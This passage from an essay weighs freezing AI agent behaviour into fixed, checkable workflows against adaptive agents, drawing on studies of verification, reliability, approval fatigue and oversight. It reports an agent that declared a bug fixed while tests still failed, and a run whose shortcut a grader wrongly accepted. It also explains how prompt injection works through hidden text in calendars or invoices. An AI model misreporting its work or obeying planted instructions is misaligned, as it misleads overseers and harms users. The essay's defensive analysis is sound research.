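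The full adaptive system scored lower on both sets, 0.78 versus 0.87 on the technical questions and 0.67 versus 0.72 on the others. On the second set it also took six times as long. Splitting questions without the self-checks slightly improved the overall score on both sets, but on the second it cut the share of questions with a key document among the first five search results from 100% to 6%.

The system used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, which fits the idea that a weak model gains little from choosing its own steps. But the fixed procedure scored 0.81 on the technical questions in one comparison and 0.87 in the other, so some of these differences may be noise. The adaptive system also followed fixed rules about when to split a question or retry, so the model had less freedom than the word "adaptive" suggests.

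*A-RAG* (2026) found the opposite with a freer design, which gave models several ways to search and let them decide which to use and when to stop. These models performed better than systems with predefined search procedures, and more consistently across questions of varying complexity. The most likely explanation for the different results is that freedom helps when a model is capable enough to use it well and has suitable tools, but the studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

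These experiments support using scripts for regular work, even when it varies in an orderly way. None of them made a task gradually less regular while keeping the script and the agent the same, so they don't show how irregular the work must be before a capable agent does better than a script.

### Fixing only the steps with a pattern

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends workflows when the structure of a task is known and agents when the task requires adaptive decisions. Many tasks need both. *LLM-as-Code* gives the example of fetching eight web pages, summarizing each and writing a report. The next page is always known, so a three-line loop can step through them. Each summary depends on the page's content, so a model has to write it.

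Fixing only the predictable decisions in a task can produce more correct results than fixing all of them or none. Suppose a task has ten decisions and all of them must be right. Eight go the same way in every case. The other two go either way equally often, depending on something only a model can judge. If an agent gets each decision right 98% of the time, it completes 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, of cases correctly. A workflow that fixes all ten decisions completes 25% correctly, because its fixed choice for each of the other two is right only half the time. A workflow that fixes the eight predictable decisions and leaves two to the model completes 0.98², or 96%, correctly.

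This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects one later. The advantage also shrinks as models improve. At 99.9% accuracy per decision, the agent completes 99.0% of cases and the mixed workflow 99.8%. The mixed workflow would still be cheaper, and reviewers would have only two uncertain decisions to examine.

Human organizations also combine fixed rules with improvisation. Davis and colleagues describe how Yahoo's managers followed two rules for alliances and improvised the rest: the basic service had to be free, and no deal could be exclusive. In the simulation, such "simple rules", with three to five fixed positions, worked reasonably well in predictable environments and were the only good choice in unpredictable ones.

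Companies that use agents often choose this middle course too. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 16 of 20 case studies used predefined workflows. In one, the system always looked up a patient's insurance coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks, but an agent decided how to carry out each step. Only one of the 20 let agents explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated test environment. Teams said they wanted control and human oversight, so these figures reflect what companies preferred in 2025 and don't measure which design performed best. Malik describes a similar arrangement at Microsoft, in which agents reason freely within a limited part of the job, and code then checks the result before the next part begins.

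Sometimes the regular part of the work is a convention that nobody could work out by reasoning. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gave an agent 12 tasks twice, once with brief instructions and once with exact file locations and formats. The detailed instructions improved accuracy on most tasks, with large gains for jobs such as calculating a client's net worth, but made little difference on five others. Even a very capable agent may not guess where a firm stores its files, but someone can specify the location because it is the same every time.

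Partial freezing works best when an irregular decision doesn't change which steps follow. In the compiled alarm workflow, both model calls supply a value that the code uses later, and the next step is the same whatever the model answers. A customer complaint, however, may call for a refund, a replacement or a fraud investigation, depending on what it says. If those are the only possibilities, a workflow can have a branch for each. If the steps of an investigation can't be predicted, the workflow should hand the case to an agent and resume only when the agent returns a result that the remaining steps can use.

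For each decision, a team can compare how often a fixed choice would have been right with how often the agent is right. This comparison needs many cases. Even if a step went the same way in 50 randomly chosen cases, exceptions could still make up as much as about 6% of all cases, more than a good agent's error rate.

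## What can be verified before a fixed procedure runs

Fifty cases that went the same way can suggest which steps to make fixed, but they don't show that the resulting workflow is right. The third premise of the argument for freezing is that people can check whether the workflow is right before it runs. Calling a workflow "verified" can mean any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence. The table applies these claims to the alarm request.

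| Claim | Method | What it can show about the alarm workflow | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The workflow is well formed | Schema check | Every step leads to another step or to the end | It moves alarms in the wrong direction |
| It reproduces the recorded runs | Replay | It makes the same changes as the agent did | It always moves alarms earlier, because every recorded request did |
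| It satisfies a stated property on all inputs | Formal proof | Exactly one alarm stays on, however many the user has | The wrong alarm stays on |
| It does what people want | Human review | "Disable the rest" includes weekend alarms | A kind of request the reviewer did not think of |

A schema check compares the workflow with the rules of its format. The software that runs García-Carrasco and colleagues' workflows also will not start a workflow if a step names an operation that does not exist, so the error appears before anything has changed rather than partway through a task such as switching off alarms.

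Replay runs the workflow on the recorded cases and compares the results. El Yadouni and Li point out that success on those cases shows only that the compiler "did not corrupt what it read". Held-out tests go further by using cases the compiler has not seen.

A proof also covers inputs that nobody thought to try. If a user moves a 00:20 alarm 40 minutes earlier, it should ring at 23:40, but a badly written program might produce a negative time. Tests with ordinary wake-up times would not reveal this. Sometimes a program can test every input, so no proof is needed. A day has 1,440 minutes, and the test requests use six amounts and two directions, so a program can try all 17,280 combinations. But a list of alarms can have any length, so a program cannot try every list, and a claim about all lists needs a proof.

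Even a workflow that passes all these checks may not do what the user wants. In García-Carrasco and colleagues' alarm example, the user wants to sleep later because the next day is a holiday. A workflow that switches off the other alarms and never switches them back on could let this user oversleep the day after the holiday. To notice the problem, someone has to think about why people make the request.

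### What a run of successes shows

Suppose a workflow succeeds on a share s of all cases. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is sⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

s = 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% lower bound on the workflow's true success rate. If the true rate were lower, the workflow would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

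| Successes without a failure | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.94 |
| 299 | 0.99 |
| 2,995 | 0.999 |

One failure lowers the bound noticeably. García-Carrasco and colleagues' agent scored 29 out of 30, which gives a bound of about 0.85, compared with 0.90 for the workflows, which scored 30 out of 30.

At the measured cost and speed of the alarm workflow, 2,995 test runs would cost about 10 cents and take half an hour. Most of the effort would go into collecting 2,995 realistic requests and working out the correct result for each.

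The tests also have to be independent. Running the same alarm case 50 times gives some evidence about an agent, which may act differently each time, but almost none about code that does the same thing every time. Even different cases can overlap. The ten held-out alarm cases used at most six different instructions, so they count as at most six tests of how the workflow handles wording, and the bound for six tests is only 0.61.

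The tests also stop being independent when a team repairs a workflow after a failure and runs the same tests again. If the team repeats this until all 50 pass, it has fitted the workflow to those cases and needs new ones before it can use the formula.

The bound's most serious limitation is that it applies only to cases drawn from the same mix as the tests. Suppose a workflow passes 50 tests based on last year's requests, and then the company opens a branch abroad. If 10% of the new requests are in a language the workflow cannot read, the guaranteed success rate falls from 0.94 to 0.9 × 0.94, or about 0.85. The company could not estimate that share from last year's requests, however many it tested. A rule that freezes a task after a set number of clean runs has the same limitation.

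### Tests made from the same traces

If the traces omit something, tests made from them will omit it too. If a compiler keeps repairing a workflow until it matches the traces, the finished workflow should pass a replay test whether or not it works on anything else.

Setting some traces aside for testing helps, but it can only catch failures in the kinds of cases the log contains. Suppose the alarm app returns 20 alarms at a time, and no user in the log has more than 20. An agent that reads only the first page will succeed in every trace. The compiler will copy this behavior into the workflow, which will pass every test made from the traces set aside. But it will leave an alarm on for the first user who has 21.

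Counting the individual tests a workflow passes can also hide failures. García-Carrasco and colleagues' one-trace alarm workflow passed 59 of the 80 tests on ten new cases but solved only four of those cases. Some of the tests probably check that the workflow left unrelated data alone, which a workflow can do even when it moves the wrong alarm. The number of completed requests matters more to a user.

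A team needs information from outside the traces to find gaps in them. Someone who has not read the traces can write new requests, or a person who knows the app can list unusual accounts, such as one with no alarms or two wake-up alarms. The team can also run the workflow and a fresh agent on the same new requests and examine any differences. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) recommends a similar technique, differential fuzzing, for checking a formal model against the program it describes. A program generates many inputs, feeds them to both and compares the outputs. Agreement is weaker evidence if both versions came from the same source, because they may share a mistake, such as reading only the first page.

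### Proving that the steps fit together

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check, to check agent workflows before they run. The order of steps in these workflows is fixed, but most steps are instructions for a model to carry out, such as "find the cause of the bug".

Lean4Agent first checks the workflow's structure. In one example, four searches for research papers run in parallel, and a later step is supposed to merge their results. But no step passes the results out of the parallel branches, so the merging step would have nothing to read.

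The next check covers what each step needs and produces. A *precondition* must be true before a step runs, and a *postcondition* should be true afterward. In the alarm workflow, the step that changes the time needs the number of an existing alarm and a direction, both of which earlier steps must supply. Lean4Agent has a model write these conditions from the instructions, then uses Lean to prove that the starting inputs and earlier postconditions satisfy every precondition.

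The proof assumes that if a step's preconditions hold, the model can carry out the step in a way that makes its postconditions hold. Wang and colleagues call this assumption *LLMExec*. It does not require the model to succeed every time. If a workflow has ten model steps that each meet the assumption and succeed 95% of the time, all ten succeed in about 60% of runs. Passing verification therefore shows that a workflow's plan is coherent, but not how often the plan will work. A workflow that fails verification may still produce correct answers, because a model can sometimes make up for missing information.

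To see whether Lean4Agent's check predicts performance, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write candidate workflows for fixing hard software bugs and for answering questions about AI papers. All of the workflows they tested had passed an ordinary format check. For each kind of work, they chose three workflows that passed Lean4Agent's check and three that failed it, and ran them with five other models.

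| Work | Solved by workflows that passed | Solved by workflows that failed | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 software bugs | 58.3% | 43.5% | 14.8 (10.0 to 19.6) |
| 100 questions about papers | 36.6% | 27.5% | 9.1 (5.7 to 13.1) |

The passing workflows did better, but they still failed on about four in ten bugs and nearly two thirds of the questions. The comparison also involves only six workflows for each kind of work, so the passing ones could have been better for other reasons. A repair experiment is more convincing. One failing workflow ran each step in a separate conversation, although later instructions referred to earlier findings. Wang and colleagues changed the workflow only to let each step see the earlier ones. The share of bugs solved rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5.

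Some of the check's value comes from rules that people wrote about good working methods. For multiple-choice questions, one rule requires the workflow to judge the options independently or all together, so that the verdict on one does not influence the next. Of 40 workflows for these questions, 21 failed the full check, but only 8 failed after Wang and colleagues removed the rules about the workflow as a whole. Lean can prove that a workflow follows such a rule, but people have to decide whether the rule is good.

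The model that wrote the conditions was fairly reliable. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 of them by hand and found errors in 36, nearly all of which made a condition too lenient. Correcting the errors did not change which workflows passed. Asking a model to score a workflow as a whole worked less well. GPT-5.5 gave the failing bug-fixing workflows a higher average score than the passing ones (5.7 versus 3.3), although it mostly agreed with Lean4Agent about the workflows for reading papers. According to Wang and colleagues, it often overlooked whether a step had access to the information it needed.

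Lean4Agent also checks the record of a run afterward to see whether each step met its postconditions. Code can check 1,302 of the 1,460 conditions, and a model judges the other 158, such as whether there is enough evidence that a fix is complete. In one run, the check identified the step where an agent had declared a bug fixed while tests were still failing. Wang and colleagues used such findings to revise the workflows and try again, which solved another 7.5% of the bugs on average. Part of that gain may come simply from having another attempt with test feedback.

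### The falling cost of proof

Most software teams have never used formal proof, because experts had to write the proofs by hand. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

AI has greatly reduced this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presents proofs covering 123 open-source libraries, which Claude wrote in a project with the verification company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). While writing them, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

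These proofs establish much less about each library than the seL4 proof does about its system. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification says. The library proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program passes data to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they address whether a program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. They apply to inputs under 64 MB on a modeled processor and operating system. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file could still meet this standard.

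Other projects give a better idea of how much human work remains. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook into Lean and proved the translations correct. People spent about two days on six of the hardest. Theorem estimates that the verification alone would have taken 2.5 person-years by hand. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) supervised an agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software along with proofs about it, and found that this took 20 to 40 times less effort than verifying it by hand. But the proofs missed several critical defects.

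A small program can check a machine-written proof, so people don't have to read all of it, but they do have to read what it takes for granted. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal with about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof relies on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which state the properties and describe how the processor behaves.

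The same would be true of an alarm workflow on a smaller scale. A model could probably write a proof about the workflow's 16 steps easily, but someone would still have to describe what the alarm app does when a program changes a time, and what counts as a correct result. If the description of the app is wrong, the proof may not apply to the real one. The software that a proof relies on can also contain errors. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error in a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The error came from the software that runs Lean programs.

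### When the proof is about the wrong thing

Models can also write the statement to be proved, but it may not match what people meant. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model wrote the statement for whole numbers only. No whole number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the if-then statement is true whatever its conclusion. Lean would therefore accept a proof of the translated statement, even though the original claim is false.

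An alarm proof could go wrong in the same way. The statement "if the user has exactly one alarm, the workflow disables the rest" is true even of a workflow that disables nothing, because there are no other alarms to disable. Someone who sees only that the proof passed would not know this.

These errors are common enough to matter. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of the Lean statements an agent wrote passed the format check, but only 60.5% expressed the intended meaning. In another, models that judged machine-written specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, argue that the hard part is now choosing what to prove and describing the system accurately.

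People should therefore review a workflow's stated properties as well as its steps. They can test the properties by looking for a bad workflow that would satisfy them. For example, a workflow that leaves the wrong alarm on can still satisfy "exactly one alarm stays on." The property "the alarm named in the request stays on" rules that out, but it depends on what the request means, and in the alarm workflow a model decides that.

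### Proofs around a model call

A proof about code can cover every answer a model is allowed to give, though it does not show that the model will answer correctly. The compiled alarm workflow uses a model to decide which alarm the user means and which way to move it. Each question has two possible answers, so there are four combinations.

A proof can therefore assume the model may return any of the four combinations. It could show that, for each combination and every list of alarms, the code moves the selected alarm by the requested amount, disables the others and deletes nothing. Anyone attempting the proof would also have to decide what should happen if the user has two wake-up alarms or none.

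Suppose the team tries to prove that the workflow never disables the alarm the user asked to keep. The proof will fail because the model can answer "go-to-sleep" when the user meant "wake-up". *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* explains that disproving a property produces a specific case that breaks it. Here, that case shows the team that the property depends entirely on the model's answer.

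One remedy is to measure how often the model is right. If a proof covers the code for every answer, the remaining tests only need to compare the model's answers with what users meant, so the team can run them on a list of requests without an alarm app. If the model answers both questions correctly for 299 independently chosen requests, its success rate on similar requests is probably at least 99%.

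Another remedy is to add a guard. If the code asks the user to confirm before it switches off a wake-up alarm, a proof can show that the code never switches off the alarm without confirmation, whatever the model outputs. The model can still make a mistake, but the user has a chance to catch it.

The same approach works when a model returns a number or text instead of choosing from a list. Suppose a model reads a user's request and returns how many minutes to move an alarm, and the format allows any whole number. A proof that the alarm never moves by more than two hours would fail, because the model could return 40,000. If the code rejects numbers outside the permitted range, the two-hour limit holds whatever the model returns, though the model could still return 40 when the user wrote 50.

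This matters more when a wrong answer can do serious harm. In El Yadouni and Li's Venmo workflow, a model chooses who receives a money request. Their compiler adds a human approval step only if it cannot determine how to obtain a value that an irreversible action needs. Asking a model counts as a way to obtain the value, so the compiler adds no approval step here. A proof could show that every request goes to one of the user's contacts for the amount the user typed, but if two contacts are called Sam, it could not show that the request goes to the right one. El Yadouni and Li recommend additional approval for irreversible actions, which would let the user check the recipient before the request goes out.

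## What predictability and oversight gain

The fourth premise of the argument for freezing an agent's behavior is that a checked procedure is easier to predict and oversee than the agent it replaces. If so, people can do most of the checking once. Asking a user to confirm every money request brings back some of the work that freezing should save, because a person has to take part in every run.

### Repeatable, predictable and correct

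*Repeatability* means that the same input always leads to the same actions and result. *Predictability* means that someone can tell beforehand what a system will do with a given input. *Correctness* means that the result is what the user wanted.

Repeatability, predictability and correctness don't always occur together. A workflow that always moves alarms earlier is repeatable and predictable, but it is wrong whenever the user wants to sleep longer. An agent that works out the right alarm time in a different way each morning is correct but not repeatable. A program with thousands of tangled branches may repeat its behavior exactly even though nobody can predict what it will do.

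Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure an agent's consistency separately from its success. If an agent succeeds on a share p of repeated attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

This measure is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. It is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, and only 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time.

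Researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on general-assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but reliability improved only a little. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to solve a task. The models in the study have since been replaced by newer ones, but the pattern suggests that a team should not count on a better model to make its agent repeatable.

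### Three ways to run 120 tasks

FlashScript most directly compares an agent, an agent with written advice and a compiled program. Sabouri and colleagues used 12 request templates with ten instances each. A typical request asks for a line plot of engaged users if their number has fallen more than 10% since a given date. The agent has to read the data, calculate the change and decide whether to draw the plot.

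The plain agent first ran three times on every task, and the benchmark's grader picked the best run for each template. A coding agent using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then wrote a skill and a program based on that run. The skilled agent and the programs also ran three times on each task. The plain and skilled agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, which also handled the model calls left in the programs.

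| | Plain agent | Agent with skill | Compiled program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89% | 97% | 100% |
| Tasks correct in all three runs | 79% | 96% | 100% |
| Repeats with the same outcome as the first run | 82% | 99% | 100% |
| Repeats with the same tool calls as the first run | 72% | 97% | 100% |
| Input tokens per run | 21,986 | 23,138 | 321 |
| Time per run | 4.3 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

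An agent can be consistent and still be wrong. The skilled agent made 11 errors across five tasks, each run three times, so it must have failed at least one task in all three runs. Someone who reran that task to check the answer would not have found the error.

The programs also solved all 108 instances that their author had not seen, compared with 96% for the skilled agent and 90% for the plain one. This was partly because the tasks required little judgment. The model only interpreted parts of the request and worded the reply, while code made every decision about the data. A program that used a model to judge whether a rental listing was a scam might be less repeatable, because its result would depend on the model's answer.

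The largest difference appeared when Sabouri and colleagues combined up to ten independent requests in one prompt. The programs still got every request right, but the skilled agent's accuracy fell to about 23%. With ten requests, it matched the outcome of its first run only 10% of the time. It had the skills for all the requests at once and seemed to mix them up, drawing plots that nobody had asked for and omitting requested ones.

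If the skilled agent had handled each of the ten requests with its usual 97% accuracy, it would have got all ten right about 74% of the time. Most of the drop therefore comes from combining the requests. A team could probably avoid much of it by giving the agent one request at a time, and a stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might also do better. But the result shows that an agent's consistency on small jobs is a poor guide to its consistency on a large one.

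### The shortcut that passed the test

One template required a comparison of percentage growth, but the best recorded run had compared totals. The grader accepted the run's answer because both methods happened to give the same result. With other data, they can give different results. If daily visits rise from 100 to 110 while purchases rise from 20 to 30, visits have the larger total, but purchases have grown by 50% and visits by only 10%.

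The skill preserved the shortcut, and the agent's accuracy on that template fell to 67%, compared with 87% without the skill. About ten of the skilled agent's 11 errors came from the 30 runs on that template.

The program avoided the shortcut because the coding agent had to plan before it wrote any code. The coding agent also had the request template, so it could see that the run had not done what the request asked. It wrote the skill from the run alone. The gap in accuracy between the skill and the program on these tasks may come more from how the coding agent wrote them than from whether code or a model carried them out. A skill written with the same care might have been just as accurate, though the agent would still have had to follow it.

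A further experiment by Sabouri and colleagues supports this. They had the coding agent write programs from the run alone, the template alone, and both. Programs from the run alone were too specific. Programs from the template alone were as accurate as programs from both, but adding the run reduced average model calls from 1.8 to 1.5 because it supplied values that the program could store. It also gave reviewers a record of the agent's decisions to examine. Planning mattered too. With simpler instructions, programs from the template were 96% accurate and programs from a run were 88% accurate, and they failed on reworded requests and unusual cases.

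So the recorded behavior made the programs cheaper and easier to review, but their correctness came from the task description. Methods that compile from traces alone lack this safeguard. García-Carrasco and colleagues' compiler, for example, receives no task description, so it could detect such a shortcut only if another trace contradicted it.

Freezing an agent's behavior can also remove a sign that something is wrong. If an agent takes a shortcut on some runs and not on others, its answers will sometimes disagree, which gives people a reason to investigate. A program with the shortcut built in gives the same wrong answer every time. But once someone notices the error, a single correction fixes all later runs.

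### What an overseer can do with fixed steps

The first benefit of a fixed procedure is that an overseer can read it before it runs. To find out whether the alarm workflow ever deletes an alarm, the overseer can check its 16 steps for a delete operation. If an agent has permission to delete alarms, its past runs can show at most that deletion is unlikely.

An overseer can also approve the procedure once instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some evidence that people review plans more carefully than individual actions. Users of this coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Many of the rejected plans may have been safe but not what the user wanted, so the gap doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

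An experiment with 1,053 paid testers measured that more directly. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. It was refused by 13.6% of the testers, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had little to lose in a test environment, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Still, the decline is hard to explain except as fatigue or habit, which suggests that human approval becomes a much weaker safeguard as requests accumulate.

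The alternative is to check only some of an agent's runs, and choosing them would be easier if the agent could flag the ones that had probably failed. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' confidence matched their overall success rate better than before. On the general-assistant tasks, however, the models had not become noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

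Fixed steps also make deviations easier to notice. Suppose a monitor flags every run whose tool calls differ from those of an approved run. At the rates in the FlashScript test, it would flag about 280 of every 1,000 repeats by the plain agent. At least 100 of those would end in the same state as the approved run, so a reviewer would spend much of their time on harmless differences. A compiled program would produce no flags unless somebody had changed it or something had gone wrong.

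For this to work, the log should record the steps, each answer from a model, each failed guard, each case that went to a fallback and each edit to the workflow itself.

### Instructions hidden in data

An attacker can hide instructions in the emails, web pages and files an agent reads, an attack called *prompt injection*. It can succeed because a model receives both its real instructions and the data as text, and may act on either. In a fixed workflow, code determines the next action and treats an email as data, whatever it contains.

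*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Before it reads any outside data, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss at a known address. Text hidden in a calendar entry cannot add another action or change the address, but it can change the email's content, because a model writes the message from the calendar's contents.

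This assistant makes a new plan for each request. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) explains that the protection comes from finishing the plan before any untrusted data arrives. That protection does not cover the request itself, which could contain hidden instructions if the user pasted in text from a malicious website. A workflow that a team approved last month has an advantage here because its steps were set before anyone wrote the request.

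Hidden text can still influence any model call that reads it. In another example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a separate model call examines each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause a wrong answer about itself, but it cannot make the system open other files or send them elsewhere. This greatly limits what an attacker can do, but if the workflow then pays every invoice it finds, one wrong answer is enough to cause harm.

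The protection disappears if a step runs model-generated text, because the text can contain new actions. A fallback that hands unusual cases to an adaptive agent can also weaken the protection, because an attacker can try to make a case look unusual. That agent therefore needs tighter permissions.

### Does each step toward code improve safety?

Malik makes the strongest claim about oversight, arguing that every move from an agent toward fixed code preserves or improves safety. Malik compares three forms of the same procedure on four properties, including "blast radius", which is how much damage a mistaken action can do.

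| Property | Agent-led | Fixed steps with model calls | Code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditability | Full trace | Full trace | Full trace |
| Reproducibility | About 50% | About 90% | 100% |
| Control of blast radius | A person approves changes | Code checks the form of each action | People can check the logic in advance |
| Compliance with rules | Depends on a person being present | Built in | Built in |

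No property gets worse from left to right, so Malik concludes that safety and cost "improve together rather than trading off". That follows only if these four properties cover everything that matters for safety. They leave out how each form handles unfamiliar cases, where an agent may well do better than code.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent makes a harmful mistake in 2% of familiar cases and 10% of unfamiliar ones, while the code that replaces it makes one in 0.5% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones. The code is safer than the agent only if fewer than about 3% of cases are unfamiliar, even though it is better on all four of Malik's properties.

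Malik's system deals with part of this problem by sending new kinds of incidents to an agent, but this works only if the system detects that they are new. The production results come from one organization and include no comparison of the same procedure's safety before and after more of it was turned into code.

Some of the four properties also help less than they seem to. Reproducibility helps people find the cause of a mistake, but it also means the procedure repeats its mistakes. Compliance is "built in" only if the code expresses the rule correctly. Checking code in advance limits the blast radius only if people check for the right problem.

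An outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, shows how far a mistake in ordinary automation can spread. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes software that keeps a database service's network addresses up to date. One program writes plans for where to send traffic, and three copies of another program apply them. Before a copy starts applying a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

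On October 19, 2025, one copy ran unusually slowly. A second copy applied a newer plan, but the slow copy had already made its check, so it overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address for the service across a region. The automation could not repair the damage. Customers could not connect to the database for nearly three hours, and related problems continued into the next afternoon.

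The software had a safeguard against this mistake, but it relied on little time passing between the check and the change. The fault also depended on timing, so running the same code again would usually not have reproduced it. The outage shows that replacing human approval with fixed logic can make a fault's damage more widespread, because the logic acts everywhere at once and nobody is there to stop it. One outage cannot show how often such faults occur, or that an agent would have done better. Malik's argument supports the narrower claim that fixed code is easier to reproduce and inspect than an agent on the kinds of cases people have checked.

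### Enabling and coercive rules

Fixed steps also affect the people who work with them. Some studies found that written procedures frustrate employees, while others found that they help. To explain this difference, *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) distinguishes *enabling* procedures, which help people master their work, from *coercive* ones, which force people to comply.

At one company, engineers wrote the procedures and workers had to sign them like contracts. Management wanted a record in case of quality problems. The workers thought the signatures were meant to protect their superiors, and they secretly worked around the rules. At NUMMI, a car plant in California that used Toyota's methods, the procedures were at least as detailed, but the workers timed their own jobs and helped write the instructions. If someone departed from a procedure, the plant took it as a sign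 that the worker needed training or the procedure needed changing.

Adler and Borys identify four features that make a procedure enabling. The examples below apply them to a workflow that handles refunds.

| Feature | What people can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Fix a breakdown themselves | A clerk corrects a misread order number and resumes the run |
| Internal transparency | See how the procedure works and why | Each step states its reason |
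| Global transparency | See how it fits into the wider process | The clerk can see what the finance team does next |
| Flexibility | Depart from it when a case calls for that | The clerk skips a step and records why |

These features matter for oversight because the people closest to a workflow are often the first to see that it is wrong. Clerks who understand why a step exists can tell when the reason no longer applies, but they have little chance of noticing, and little reason to look, if all they know how to do is press "approve".

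Another company in the study found that engineers under time pressure were secretly skipping steps in its process for changing product designs. Some of those steps were unnecessary in certain cases. The company replaced the process with four versions and guidance on which to use, so engineers could take the shortcuts openly. A team could similarly use a workflow's log of overrides to find steps that some cases don't need.

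An organization could also use the log to punish people. Adler and Borys describe a tracking system meant to help engineers, but some managers started using it to criticize rival departments. A senior manager intervened and insisted that procedures serve as "tools, not weapons". If clerks expect to get into trouble for overriding a workflow, they will probably avoid leaving a record, and the log will no longer show where the workflow fails.

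Adler and Borys support their theory with cases and earlier research rather than a direct test. Every override also brings back some of the variation that fixing the procedure removed, so a company might let clerks skip a courtesy email on their own judgment but require a second person's approval to skip a fraud check.

### Whether people keep checking

Once a procedure has worked for a while, people may stop watching it. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system looked for faults. The share of faults the system caught stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others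 at noticing the faults it missed.

This casts some doubt on the fourth premise, because a fixed workflow is about as constant as automation can be. Its steadiness makes it easy to predict but may also make people pay less attention. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports that both experts and beginners become complacent and that practice alone does not prevent it. But Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people detected faults very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. The problem seems to be divided attention, which is usual for someone overseeing a workflow alongside other work.

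A fault in a fixed rule can go undiscovered for years. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines rules at a Boston hospital that remind doctors to order tests. One rule called for an annual thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009, someone changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. It kept working for existing patients, whose records still had the old code, but missed new ones. Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear during a demonstration. By then the rule had failed to issue an estimated 9,774 reminders, though many would have been repeats for the same patient.

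Another rule, for lead tests in two-year-olds, failed for 850 days after somebody added two conditions to it, apparently by mistake. The official change log had no entry for the edit and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. A fixed procedure is therefore easy to audit only if the organization also keeps a reliable record of its changes.

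Faults that produced too many reminders were found much sooner than faults that left reminders out. Users complained immediately when a software upgrade caused the system to recommend mammograms for a two-month-old boy, but a missing reminder gives them nothing to complain about. Even so, in a small survey of hospitals' chief medical information officers, 24 of 29 said they had learned of faults from users, and only nine mentioned ongoing testing.

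Wright and colleagues found the lead-test fault by plotting how often each of the hospital's 201 active reminders appeared. The count for that rule dropped to zero, while the counts for one-, three- and four-year-olds continued as before. A program can keep the same kind of count for each branch of a workflow and alert a person when it changes, so nobody has to keep watching a workflow that almost always works.

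## What robustness a fixed procedure loses

The hospital's thyroid rule failed because it searched for a heart drug under a code that the hospital had stopped using. A doctor reading the same record would have recognized the drug, and a capable AI agent probably would have too. The fifth premise of the argument for freezing is that any loss of flexibility is small or recoverable, but in this case nobody noticed the loss for more than three years.

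A fixed procedure can lose robustness in three ways. It can fail on a case nobody planned for, such as a request to move an alarm only on weekdays. It can keep using a familiar method after a better one becomes available. If the alarm app adds a command that switches off every alarm at once, the procedure will still switch them off one by one. It can also stop improving, because it never tries another method.

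A failed case may lead to a complaint. A clumsy method still gives the right result, so people may notice only that it is slow, and an improvement that nobody discovers leaves no trace.

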